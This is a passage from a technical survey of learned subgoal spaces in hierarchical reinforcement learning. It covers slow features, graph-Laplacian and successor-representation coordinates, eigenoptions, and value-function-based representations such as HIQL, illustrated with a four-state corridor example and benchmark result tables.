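Some slow features are irrelevant or beyond the worker's control. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested methods that learn φ by predicting future latent states, using videos of a moving dot. The methods located the dot well when the background noise changed in every frame but failed when the noise stayed fixed, probably because φ encoded the background instead of the dot.

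*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (Gulati and Nemenman, 2026) traces this failure in contrastive methods to the choice of states that training pushes apart. If the states come from different trajectories, φ can tell them apart perfectly by encoding a background that is constant within each trajectory. When both states came from the same trajectory, φ recovered the position of the dot and, in a second experiment, the angle of a real pendulum, despite strong fixed noise.

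LESSON already takes both states from one trajectory. If φ encoded lighting that stayed constant throughout each episode, the pull term would be 0 but the push term would stay at 1, so the loss would be as high as for a constant φ. The remaining danger is noise that changes gradually. Gulati and Nemenman found the largest errors when the noise lasted about as long as the trajectory.

In LESSON, the corresponding time scale is c. A clock that advances by 1/20 per step gives a loss of 0.0025 on every triplet in the example above. The ant's position gives a loss this low only while the ant walks steadily in one direction, because the push term adds to the loss when the ant stands still or turns back. The loss would therefore favor features the worker cannot control, such as a clock, a draining battery or a steadily moving shadow, over the ant's position.

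Training φ to reveal which action led from one state to the next would exclude such features. This approach handled every type of noise in the moving-dot tests, but it captured only what the agent controlled and failed when the task required other information.

### Dependence on the agent's behavior

Slow features also depend on where the agent spent its time while collecting the data. In *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior*, Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott (2025) computed optimal slow features for a chain of 200 states, where these features match a form of Laplacian eigenvectors. When the agent moved left or right with equal probability, the features were smooth waves of even height. When it moved right with probability 0.48 instead of 0.5, the features became flat in the left part of the chain, which the agent visited often, and large in the right part, which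 it rarely visited.

A small bias has a large effect because it compounds from state to state. If the agent steps right with probability 0.48 and left otherwise, it visits the leftmost state about 55 times as often as the state 50 places to its right. The variance constraint weights each state by its number of visits, so a feature can take values up to √55 ≈ 7.4 times as large at the less visited state.

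In a subgoal space, this would place states near a goal close together just as the agent learns to go there, and the worker would receive little reward for distinguishing between them. Schüler and colleagues tested the features on a different task, approximating the optimal return from each state. Features learned from goal-directed behavior did worse than those learned from random behavior, and rescaling them by the square root of the visit frequency mostly helped. LESSON has no variance constraint, so it may not distort the space in the same way, but its replay buffer also contains more triplets from frequently visited states.

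### Tests on manipulation tasks

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) provides a test beyond locomotion. Its system plans from images at several levels, each with its own latent space. Each prediction at a higher level covers twice as many time steps as one at the level below, and the first predicted state becomes the lower level's subgoal. The loss rewards accurate prediction and has no slowness term, but predicting accurately favors slow features when fast ones are hard to predict far ahead.

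In an ant maze with images, the higher levels kept the ant's position but lost much of the information about its pose. The success rate rose from 18% with a single level to 73% with three. To separate the effect of using different latent spaces from that of planning at several time scales, Zhang and colleagues ran a hierarchy in which all levels share one space. With three levels, the version with separate spaces succeeded almost twice as often in the ant maze. Its advantage was smaller when a robot arm had to move a cube, and the two versions performed about equally when the agent had to push a T-shaped block.

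They relate how much the second level discards to the gap in speed between the fastest and slowest parts of the state. They measure each part's speed as the average of the frequencies in its movement, weighted by their strength. The second level discarded little in environments where the fastest part had less than twice the average frequency of the slowest. The manipulation datasets had small gaps, probably because the arm and the object move together much of the time. A designer can measure this ratio from recorded trajectories before training a hierarchy, but it only indicates whether speed can separate the features, not whether the task needs the slow ones.

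## Laplacian and successor-representation subgoal spaces

LESSON can place the two ends of a ⊃-shaped maze close together because its loss compares only states that are 1 or c steps apart. Spaces built from the graph Laplacian avoid this by treating the environment as a graph, in which two states are neighbors only if the agent can step from one to the other. Each eigenvector of the Laplacian assigns a number to every state, so a few eigenvectors together can serve as φ.

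Designers can train the worker to reach states where the value of one of these eigenvectors is as high or as low as possible, or they can let the manager pick a point in the space of several eigenvectors and reward the worker for getting close to it.

### The Laplacian of a four-state corridor

Suppose a corridor has four states in a row. Its graph Laplacian is L = D − A, where A has a 1 for each pair of neighboring states and 0 elsewhere, and D has each state's number of neighbors on its diagonal.

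| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| State 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

An eigenvector e is a list of numbers, one per state, for which Le = λe, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. If the squares of the entries sum to 1, λ equals the sum of (e(s) − e(s′))² over all pairs of neighbors, so an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue changes little between neighboring states. The table lists the four eigenvectors, each scaled so that the squares of its entries sum to 2.

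| Eigenvector | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₀ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| e₁ | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.92 | 0.59 |
| e₂ | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 2 |
| e₃ | 0.38 | −0.92 | 0.92 | −0.38 | 3.41 |

The constant e₀ does not distinguish between states, so designers discard it. The next eigenvector, e₁, falls steadily from one end of the corridor to the other, while e₂ separates the ends from the middle. If the corridor bent around a wall until states 1 and 4 almost touched, L and its eigenvectors would stay the same, because the agent still could not step through the wall.

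### Climbing one eigenvector

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, turned each eigenvector into a behavior that they call an eigenoption. The worker's reward for moving from s to s′ is

r = e(s′) − e(s).

With e₂, the worker earns 1.41 for stepping from state 2 to state 1 or from state 3 to state 4, and nothing for moving between states 2 and 3. It therefore learns to reach an end of the corridor, and discounting makes it prefer the nearer one. The manager has to use e₁ to send the worker to the left end specifically. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so Machado and colleagues also train an option on −e. The option for −e₂ leads to the middle.

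Each eigenoption has an added "terminate" action with a value of 0. The option stops in any state where no other action has a positive value, because the worker can no longer expect to gain reward there. If the number of states is finite and γ is below 1, every eigenoption provably has at least one such state.

The discount factor affects where the option stops. e₃ is highest in state 3, but a worker in state 1 has to lose 1.31 before it can gain 1.85. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return for going to state 3 is −1.31 + 0.9 × 1.85 ≈ 0.36, so the option continues. With γ = 0.5, the return is about −0.38, so the option stops in state 1.

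This rule requires accurate value estimates. Klissarov and Machado (2023), in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, use neural networks and instead stop each option with probability 1/10 at every step. The manager's command then means "move this way for a while" rather than "go to the end".

### Reaching a point in the space of several eigenvectors

With φ(s) = (e₁(s), e₂(s)), only state 1 maps to the subgoal (0.92, 0.71), although e₂ alone does not distinguish state 1 from state 4. The manager can also choose state 2 as a subgoal, whereas an option that follows e₁ would not stop there.

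A weighted sum of eigenvectors is an intermediate option. The manager chooses weights w, and the worker earns w·(φ(s′) − φ(s)). With weights (1, −1), w·φ(s) is 0.22, 1.09, 0.32 and −1.63 in the four states, so the worker heads for state 2. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) develops this idea, using the first k eigenvectors as a basis for arbitrary reward functions. It bounds the error from dropping the other eigenvectors and shows that an error in the reward grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ) in the estimated return.

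However, weighted sums cannot single out every state. In a square room, the two slowest eigenvectors roughly represent horizontal and vertical position, and any weighted sum of them is highest in a corner or along a wall. A reward based on distance to the subgoal can send the worker to the center.

### Why distances need reweighting

Straight-line distance between eigenvector coordinates is a poor measure of how hard it is to reach one state from another. The table shows squared distances in the corridor, with each eigenvector scaled to length 1.

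| States | Steps apart | e₁ and e₂ | e₁, e₂ and e₃ | e₁ and e₂, reweighted | All three, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.15 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.29 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.85 | 2 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 1.71 | 2 | 2.91 | 3 |

Suppose the worker is in state 4 and its subgoal is state 1. It must first move to state 3, but in the space of e₁ and e₂ this raises its squared distance to the subgoal from 1.71 to 1.85, so its reward falls even though it moved in the right direction. Adding e₃ makes every pair of states equally far apart, so the distance gives the worker no guidance until it reaches state 1. Distances are equal in this way in any graph if φ includes all the eigenvectors at equal length.

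Dividing each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue solves the problem in this example. It stretches the slow coordinates relative to the fast ones, so large-scale position counts for more. With all three eigenvectors, the squared distance equals the number of steps. Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, credit Wang and colleagues with identifying the mismatch in 2022 and proposing this kind of reweighting under the name "reachability-aware".

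In general, the reweighted squared distance is proportional to the commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one state to another and back. In the corridor, the commute time between states 1 and 2 is 6 steps, between 1 and 3 it is 12, and between 1 and 4 it is 18. A competent worker does not walk at random, so commute time can still be a poor measure of how many steps it needs. If the four states formed a ring, opposite states would be twice as far apart as neighbors, but their commute time would be 8 steps, compared with 6 for neighbors.

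### The successor representation

The successor representation is a matrix M whose entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s. If P contains the transition probabilities under the agent's policy, then

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹.

If Pe = μe, it follows that Me = e/(1 − γμ). P and M therefore share their eigenvectors, and only the eigenvalues differ.

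If an agent in the corridor moves left or right with equal probability and stays put when it walks into an end wall, then P = I − L/2, so the Laplacian's eigenvectors e₀ to e₃ are also the eigenvectors of M. With γ = 0.9, their eigenvalues in M are 10, 2.75, 1 and 0.61. The slowest eigenvectors therefore have the smallest eigenvalues in L and the largest in M. The normalized Laplacian adjusts for states having different numbers of neighbors, and its eigenvectors match those of M once each entry is rescaled according to its state's number of neighbors.

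An agent can estimate M from experience without first building a graph. After each step from s to s′, it moves M(s, j) toward γM(s′, j) for every state j except s, and moves M(s, s) toward 1 + γM(s′, s). *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to discover options while the agent explores.

The rows of M could also serve as φ directly. With γ = 0.9, the distances from state 1 to the other three states are 1.56, 2.74 and 3.61, which is the correct order. But each row has one entry per state, so in a maze with 1,000 states the manager would have to choose 1,000 coordinates. Keeping only the leading eigenvectors makes the space much smaller.

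### The link to slow features

On a graph, slow feature analysis minimizes the average squared change in a feature between neighboring states, weighted by how often the agent moves between them. Laplacian eigenvectors with small eigenvalues minimize the same quantity under matching constraints. Requiring features to have a mean of 0 excludes the constant eigenvector, and requiring them to have equal variance and no correlation corresponds to requiring eigenvectors to have equal length and be at right angles to each other.

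Machado et al. (2017) credit Sprekeler (2011) with proving that slow feature analysis is equivalent to computing the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, for a suitable choice of graph weights. When slow feature analysis is restricted to a limited set of functions, as it usually is, it only approximates these eigenvectors.

### Learning the eigenvectors with a neural network

Computing all the eigenvectors of a graph with n states takes on the order of n³ operations, and with camera images an agent may never see the same state twice. Wu, Tucker and Nachum therefore proposed in 2018 to train a network φ on sampled transitions, using what researchers call the graph-drawing objective. As Giorgi and colleagues write it, the loss is

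E[Σᵢ (φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′))²] + β E[Σᵢⱼ (φᵢ(u)φⱼ(u) − δᵢⱼ)(φᵢ(v)φⱼ(v) − δᵢⱼ)].

Here s′ is the state that follows s, u and v are two states drawn independently, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The first term makes every output change slowly. The second penalizes outputs that are correlated or have the wrong size, and β sets its weight. Because u and v are independent, the average of the product equals the square of the average error. Using the same state in both factors would give a biased estimate of that square.

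This loss is the same for the eigenvectors and for rotated mixtures of them. If R is a rotation, Rφ changes by exactly as much per step as φ, and its outputs are still uncorrelated. Rotation does not harm a worker rewarded by plain distance to a point, as in Dwiel and colleagues' test with rotated coordinates. But an eigenoption follows a single output. Mixing e₁ and e₂ equally gives an output with the values 1.15, −0.23, −0.77 and −0.15, and a worker that descends it stops in state 3 instead of at an end. Reweighting also requires separate eigenvectors, because each has its own eigenvalue.

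In 2021, Wang and colleagues removed the ambiguity by weighting the outputs differently in the first term. With d outputs, the first gets weight d, the next d − 1, and so on down to 1. The table shows the first term in the corridor for two outputs.

| Outputs | Equal weights | Weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| e₁, then e₂ | 2.59 | 3.17 |
| The two mixed by a 45-degree rotation | 2.59 | 3.88 |
| e₂, then e₁ | 2.59 | 4.59 |

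Only the correct eigenvectors in the correct order now minimize the loss. The penalty weight β still needs tuning, and the loss does not directly give the eigenvalues.

The augmented-Lagrangian method that Gomez, Bowling and Machado published in 2023 addresses both issues. Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*, give its objective, which in the notation used here is

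Σᵢ ⟨φᵢ, Lφᵢ⟩ + Σⱼ Σₖ≤ⱼ βⱼₖ(⟨φⱼ, [φₖ]⟩ − δⱼₖ) + b Σⱼ Σₖ≤ⱼ (⟨φⱼ, [φₖ]⟩ − δⱼₖ)².

The angle brackets stand for an inner product over states, and the square brackets mean that training treats φₖ as a constant when computing the gradient. Each output therefore has to be uncorrelated with the earlier outputs, which do not adjust to it. The first output learns the slowest function, the second learns the slowest function uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

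Training adjusts φ to lower the objective and each multiplier βⱼₖ to raise it, which increases the penalty on any constraint that φ still violates. Once the constraints hold, setting the gradient for φᵢ to zero gives 2Lφᵢ + βᵢᵢφᵢ = 0, so λᵢ = −βᵢᵢ/2. The multipliers therefore provide the eigenvalues needed for reweighting. Shehmar and colleagues found that the fixed penalty weight b had little effect on the result.

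No loss can separate eigenvectors that have the same eigenvalue. In a square room, horizontal and vertical position vary equally slowly, so any rotation of the two is equally valid. A designer who keeps only one eigenvector gets an arbitrary direction across the room.

### How much the options help exploration

Machado and colleagues found in 2017 that adding a few eigenoptions to a random policy can make exploration worse in an open grid, an I-shaped maze and a gridworld with four rooms. A long option can undo dozens of single steps, so an agent with few options keeps traveling along the same routes. With more options, agents explored much faster than a random walk, and they collected the most reward with 64. Options that led only to doorways slowed exploration in the four rooms because the agent rarely reached the corners.

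In *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019) chose options specifically for exploration. The cover time is the number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state. With n states, it averages at most about n² ln n / λ, where λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian. Their method chooses options that raise λ, which lowers this bound.

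1. Find the eigenvector that belongs to λ.
2. Train one option from its lowest state to its highest state, and another in the opposite direction.
3. Add a link between the two states to the graph, and repeat.

In the corridor, the first round links states 1 and 4, which turns the graph into a ring and raises the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the L used above from 0.59 to 2. The ring has two eigenvectors with that eigenvalue, and Jinnai and colleagues prove that adding one more link cannot raise it in such a case.

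They call these covering options and compared them with eigenoptions on the four rooms, using eight options of each kind.

| Options | λ | Expected cover time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 1,094.8 |
| Eight eigenoptions | 0.054 | 695.9 |
| Eight covering options | 0.065 | 672.0 |

Covering options reduced the cover time by 39% and eigenoptions by 36%, so most of the benefit came from linking distant states, which both methods do. The analysis treats each option as a single link, although executing it takes many steps. Jinnai and colleagues also restricted each eigenoption to one starting state for the comparison, whereas in the original method it can start in almost any state.

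A covering option earns a reward of 1 only when it reaches its target, whereas eigenoptions get a reward at almost every step, which makes them easier to learn. In 2021, Machado and colleagues combined this dense reward with repeated rounds of discovery. According to Klissarov and Machado, the combined method covered the four rooms more than ten times as efficiently as a random walk.

Klissarov and Machado then replaced the tables with neural networks and the 2021 version of the loss. Their agent learned φ, the options and the task together from images. In two first-person 3D navigation tasks, it was the only method tested that consistently earned reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 2,500 within a few million steps. Random network distillation, which rewards the agent for unfamiliar observations, had run for 2 billion steps and scored higher than their agent did in 200 million.

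*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) introduced Wayfarer and tested it on a larger scale, using ten Atari games chosen for their difficulty. One of Wayfarer's networks, the manager, chooses among single actions and two options for each eigenvector, one to climb it and one to descend it. After 100 million frames, the median score was 2.51 times as high as without options, and the mean was 1.21 times as high. After 200 million frames, the median was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

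After 6% of the training in Private Eye, the option for the slowest eigenvector reached a gun that the game requires. Reaching it with single actions takes about 600 correct decisions. Wayfarer failed to earn a positive score in Pitfall!, although some of its options learned to cross a deadly puddle and jump over holes.

### Planning between points

Shehmar and colleagues used ALPS to test whether several eigenvectors together form a good subgoal space, which exploration results for eigenoptions do not show. ALPS learns from recorded trajectories. It trains φ with the augmented-Lagrangian method, reweights the coordinates and groups the recorded states into clusters. As the manager, a shortest-path algorithm finds a route through the clusters and sets the center of the next one as the subgoal. In place of a trained worker, a planner tries out action sequences in a learned model and favors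 those that keep the squared distance to the subgoal small.

One experiment compared a simplified ALPS with PcLast, a similar planner whose space comes from contrastive learning, to isolate the effect of the space. Both had to move a point through a spiral maze. With 16 clusters, ALPS succeeded 94% of the time and PcLast 60%. Without intermediate subgoals, ALPS succeeded 91% of the time and PcLast 35%, so the reweighted distance worked well even when the target was on the far side of several walls. The experiment did not compare reweighted with plain eigenvectors, so it does not show how much the reweighting contributed.

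They also compared the full system with six model-free methods, including HIQL, on a standard set of offline tasks. The "stitch" datasets contain only short trajectories that the agent has to combine.

| Task | Best model-free method | ALPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 2% | 92% |
| Ant from images, giant maze, stitch | 0% | 55% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, long trajectories | 12% | 67% |
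| Humanoid, medium maze, stitch | 88% | 68% |
| Point in a maze with teleporters, stitch | 44% | 13% |
| Robot arm, one cube | 68% | 68% |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 40% | 2% |

The largest gains came in giant mazes, where large-scale layout matters most. ALPS also plans with a learned model, so the space alone does not account for these differences.

### Dependence on the data

The transition probabilities in P depend on the policy, so the eigenvectors change when the agent behaves differently. Schüler and colleagues' chain of 200 states showed how much a slight preference for one direction can distort them. Coverage also matters. In Wang and colleagues' early experiments on options, the agent started in random places throughout the environment, so it saw the whole layout without having to explore.

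Klissarov and Machado respond to this criticism by updating φ throughout training, so that it follows the changing policy. Their online agent performed about as well as one with a separate discovery phase. It also adapted faster than the other methods when most of the passages in a nine-room maze closed during training. However, goal-directed behavior can still distort the space, and updating φ means the same option can lead somewhere else later in training.

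In 2025, Ahmed, Bhargav and Ghasemi proposed a simpler loss for online learning. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) describes a method by Vijayan and colleagues that learns eigenvectors online from images. The method gives novel states more weight in the loss, which should offset the influence of frequently visited places.

Environments with narrow passages pose a separate difficulty. Giorgi and colleagues bound the error of estimating returns from the first k eigenvectors, counting the constant one. If v is the true value function and r̄ is the reward minus its average, the error is at most

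‖r̄‖ / √(λ₂λₖ₊₁) + ‖v‖ √(2ε / (λₖ₊₁ − λₖ)),

where λ₂ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue and ε is the amount by which training misses the best possible loss. Bottlenecks make λ₂ small, which loosens the bound. In 15 × 15 grids, the measured error also rose as walls reduced the connections between states. The second term suggests choosing k where the next eigenvalue is clearly larger. The bound is about estimating returns, however, so a poor result does not necessarily mean that a worker would fail to reach its subgoals.

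### One-way transitions

Most methods replace P with a symmetric matrix such as (P + Pᵀ)/2 to obtain well-behaved eigenvectors. Suppose the agent in the corridor can drop from state 2 to state 3 but cannot climb back. The symmetric matrix still links the two states at half the usual weight, so the distance from state 3 to state 2 remains small. Reweighting cannot correct this, because any ordinary distance is the same in both directions.

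Shehmar and colleagues' tests in teleporter mazes show the practical effect. A teleporter may send the agent to another part of the maze or to an area with no way out. The learned space put the entrances and exits in the same cluster, which biased the planner toward using teleporters despite the risk. The damage varied between tasks, and ALPS still had the highest success rate of all the methods, 48%, for an ant in a teleporter maze with data from noisy exploration.

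Shehmar and colleagues suggest replacing commute time with hitting time, the expected number of steps in one direction. Giorgi and colleagues give a symmetric formula that accounts for how often the agent visits each state and doesn't require P to be symmetric. The formula assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so the environment can't contain an area with no exit.

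### Clocks, spare objects and rewards

Like slow features, Laplacian coordinates can encode things the worker cannot control, such as a countdown timer or passing traffic. To counter this, Wayfarer also trains φ's encoder to identify the first action in a recorded segment from the segment's first and last observations. Lintunen and Machado report that this addition improved performance.

The results with two cubes show a different weakness. While a robot arm moves one cube, the position of the other still affects the state's place in the graph, so two identical movements can end up far apart in the learned space. Shehmar and colleagues blame this and the nine dimensions that each cube adds to the state for the drop from 68% to 2%. They recommend splitting the representation into separate parts.

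The Laplacian also does not depend on rewards, so a designer can reuse φ for new tasks, but it can lead a worker through a low-reward area. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the successor representation with the default representation, a variant that accounts for rewards along the way, and derives eigenoptions from it. *DROGO* (2026) trains neural networks to approximate the default representation's leading eigenvector and uses it to guide agents around low-reward regions. A φ trained this way would have to change when the rewards change.

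## Subgoal spaces taken from value functions and pretrained models

Laplacian coordinates depend on how the agent moved while collecting the data. A goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) instead estimates how soon a capable agent could get from state s to goal g. If a network computes this estimate as V(s, φ(g)), where φ compresses the goal, a designer can use the compressed goals as the subgoal space. This approach is common in offline learning, and the worker then learns from changes in V instead of from a distance.

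### How HIQL trains φ, the manager and the worker

Several recent methods build on *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), which trains the system in three parts and gets φ and both policies from a single value function. The agent earns −1 per step until it reaches the goal, so without discounting, −V is the number of steps left.

1. **Value function and φ.** For a recorded step from s to s′ and a goal g, the program computes the error x = r + γV̄(s′, φ(g)) − V(s, φ(g)), where V̄ is a slowly updated copy of V. The loss is τx² if x is positive and (1 − τ)x² if it is negative. With τ above 0.5, V moves toward the best outcomes in the data instead of the average.
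2. **Manager.** Given s_t and the final goal g, the manager learns to output φ(s_{t+c}), the representation of the state that followed c steps later. Each example has the weight exp(β[V(s_{t+c}, φ(g)) − V(s_t, φ(g))]).
3. **Worker.** Given s_t and φ(s_{t+c}), the worker learns to output the recorded action a_t. The weight is exp(β[V(s_{t+1}, φ(s_{t+c})) − V(s_t, φ(s_{t+c}))]).

Both policies imitate the data but give more weight to moves that raised the value. With β = 3, an action that moved the agent one step closer to the subgoal gets a weight of about 20, and one that moved it a step farther away gets a weight of 0.05.

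Straight-line distance in φ still affects the manager's training. HIQL's manager usually outputs the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, so training penalizes its errors by their squared length in φ, whether or not they change V.

The hierarchy also makes the policies less sensitive to noise in V, which grows with distance to the goal. Park and colleagues analyze an agent on a line, T steps from its goal, with noise proportional to the true value. If the noise's standard deviation is 10% of the value and T = 100, a single policy picks the wrong direction 44% of the time. With subgoals 10 steps away, the two levels together err at most 16% of the time, because the manager compares states that differ more in value and the worker evaluates only nearby subgoals.

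Only the third part of training needs recorded actions. Park and colleagues kept the action labels for a quarter of the trajectories and used the rest, without labels, to train V and the manager. Across six datasets, the change in score ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 15.

### When two goals count as the same

If φ(g₁) = φ(g₂), V gives both goals the same value from every state. In a deterministic environment, the best action leads to the next state with the highest value, so the same actions are best for both goals. Park and colleagues use this argument to prove that φ retains enough information for an optimal policy, provided that V(s, φ(g)) equals the optimal value.

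HIQL worked better in practice when φ also received the current state, as φ(s, g), but the proof doesn't cover that version. With φ(s, g), equal outputs in state s guarantee equal values only in s, not in the next states the agent has to compare. Hyeon and colleagues give an example of this failure on a line of integers.

If V were exact, φ would not merge any goals, because V(g₁, φ(g₁)) is 0 and V(g₁, φ(g₂)) is negative for any other goal g₂. The information φ discards therefore depends on which errors in V add little to the training loss.

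Suppose two goals put the ant in the same place but in different poses, and changing pose takes 5 steps. With γ = 0.99, if the ant is already at the first goal, its value is 0 for that goal and −4.9 for the other. If the ant is 200 steps from one goal and 205 from the other, the values are −86.6 and −87.3. A φ with few outputs can therefore drop the pose and still predict V well from most of the maze.

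Irreversible differences between states are harder to leave out of φ. If a robot cannot refill a spilled cup, V for "full cup on the shelf" is −100 from every state with an empty cup, wherever the gripper is. A value function can therefore make φ sensitive to a detail that takes up few pixels or changes rarely. But if every cup in the dataset stays full, nothing in training requires φ to represent the contents.

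Park and colleagues tested HIQL with learned φ and with raw states as subgoals. The scores run from 0 to 100 and are averaged over eight runs.

| Dataset | Raw states | Learned φ |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, diverse data | 87 | 88 |
| Ant, extra-large maze, play data | 56 | 39 |
| Kitchen tasks, partial data | 46 | 65 |
| Kitchen tasks, mixed data | 37 | 68 |
| CALVIN, tabletop tasks | 23 | 44 |

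The learned space helped on the robot-arm tasks but not on the ant tasks. On CALVIN, the standard deviations are 27 and 40 points, so the difference there is uncertain.

### Errors that the manager and worker inherit

Errors in a learned value function V also distort the policy that the worker learns from it. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* plots V for an ant maze and finds high values on the wrong side of walls, wherever the straight-line distance to the goal is short. A worker trained on these values gives too much weight to actions that lead toward the wall. HIQL's manager uses the same V, so it may also pick a subgoal beside the wall.

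Chance events cause a different error. HIQL trains V without using actions, so V doesn't distinguish lucky outcomes from good decisions. Suppose the only available action leads to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1 and to a state worth −10 with probability 0.9. The average is −9, but with τ = 0.9 the loss is minimized when V is −5. The manager may then send the agent to states where it would need luck to continue.

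The length of the dataset's trajectories matters, as well as the states they cover. On OGBench, a standard set of offline goal-reaching tasks, HIQL solves a giant ant maze 65% of the time when it learns from long trajectories, but only 2% of the time when it has to combine short ones.

### Giving the value function a different form

LAVL, the method that the latent-alignment paper proposes, keeps HIQL's manager and worker but computes the value as

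V(s, g) = −‖h₁(s) − h₂(φ(g))‖,

where h₁ and h₂ are separate networks with 64 outputs each. φ has ten outputs and receives only the goal, as HIQL's proof requires. The table shows success rates over eight runs.

| Task | HIQL | LAVL |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze, long trajectories | 65% | 85% |
| Ant, giant maze, short trajectories | 2% | 82% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short trajectories | 3% | 80% |
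| Robot arm, one cube | 15% | 83% |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 6% | 42% |
| Robot arm, drawers, windows and locks | 38% | 88% |

One of the paper's ablations lists HIQL at 69% on the last task, so the gain there may be smaller.

Most of the improvement in mazes comes from the manager's new value function rather than the new subgoal space. In one test, *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* gave only the manager the new value function and kept HIQL's φ and worker value function. Success on two maze datasets rose from nearly 0% to over 80%. HIQL's φ was therefore adequate in these mazes, but the manager had been choosing poor subgoals in it.

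Using two networks lets the value from a to b differ from the value from b to a. But if every goal had a value of exactly 0 on arrival, h₁(s) would equal h₂(φ(s)) and the distance would be symmetric. LAVL can therefore represent a one-way drop only by giving some goals a negative value even when the agent has reached them. On the task with drawers and locks, this compromise worked better than three stricter formulas, one symmetric and two that obey the triangle inequality, which all scored about 20% or less.

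LAVL also penalizes large changes in V between neighboring states. The penalty raised the success rate in a giant point-mass maze from 35% to 95%, but a strong penalty lowered the success rate for the humanoid. When the policy losses also train φ, the exponential weights can make the policy gradients much larger than the value gradients, so the program divides the weights by their average.

Published scores do not always come from a learned space. The official code of CGCIVL, a 2025 successor to HIQL, can replace φ with hand-picked features such as x and y, and can drop the hierarchy. In the LAVL paper's rerun, which used a learned φ and two levels throughout, CGCIVL's average success rate on six point-mass mazes fell from 88% to 68%, and its success rate with one cube fell from 84% to 23%. The paper attributes the maze drop to losing the hand-picked features and the cube drop to the hierarchy,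 since single-level policies do better on cubes.

### Keeping φ and retraining the worker

*Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (Jawaid, 2026) keeps a subgoal space like HIQL's but gives the worker its own value functions. The worker receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the subgoal and 0 once it does. It also chooses k actions at a time, so each value update covers k steps instead of one.

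The motivation is that every update can add an error of up to ε. If a task lasts T steps, the errors add up to at most

(T/c)ε + (c/k)ε

when both levels have the same ε. For T = 1,000 and k = 1, the best choice is c ≈ 32, with a total of 63ε. With k = 5, it is c ≈ 71, with a total of 28ε. A single-level method that updates one step at a time could reach 1,000ε. Jawaid presents this as intuition and not as a guarantee for the trained system.

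Jawaid's method averaged a 53% success rate on nine OGBench tasks, compared with 42% for HIQL. Success rose from 10% to 33% in the giant humanoid maze but fell from 4% to 1% on a button puzzle, where a chunking method without a manager reached 16%. Jawaid also replaced the worker's normal distribution with a more flexible one, which helped on all nine tasks, so longer updates explain only part of the gain.

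### Describing a goal by its distances from other states

In HIQL, φ is a by-product of the value network. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) instead starts by specifying that φ should contain the number of steps an optimal agent would need to reach the goal from each state.

In the four-state corridor, the agent can drop from state 2 to state 3 but cannot climb back. The steps to state 2 from states 1 to 4 are (1, 0, ∞, ∞), and the steps to state 3 are (2, 1, 0, 1). The Laplacian method placed states 2 and 3 close together, but their dual representations are very different.

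This list is enough to choose optimal actions, because it gives the value of the goal from every next state. Park and colleagues also prove that irrelevant noise in an observation leaves the representation unchanged. The proof assumes that success is already defined as matching the underlying state, such as the positions of the arm and the objects, rather than the exact image. It therefore doesn't establish which differences between states should count.

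Listing every state is impossible in a large environment. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes an approximation that keeps only the distances from a finite set of landmark states. Park and colleagues used 64 random boards as landmarks for a small puzzle. For robots, they trained a value function of the form ψ(s)·φ(g), where ψ is a second network, and used φ(g) as the policy's goal input. They also learned a value for each action, which averages over chance outcomes and so avoids HIQL's bias toward lucky ones.

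The table gives success rates for one of the learning algorithms they tested.

| Task | Raw goal | Dual φ |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 tasks with state observations | 34% | 41% |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 35% | 60% |
| Ant dribbling a ball | 47% | 31% |
| Ant from images, large maze | 26% | 40% |
| Button puzzle from images, 4 × 4 | 65% | 0% |

On the image puzzle, the 0% score with φ may come from encoding the current image and the goal separately, rather than from φ itself. A policy with raw goals can process both images together from its first layer, but it also scored 0% when Park and colleagues made it encode them separately. A manager that outputs latent subgoals imposes the same separation, so a subgoal space may look poor because of where the subgoal enters the network. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* therefore measures the representation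 separately from how the policy combines it with the state.

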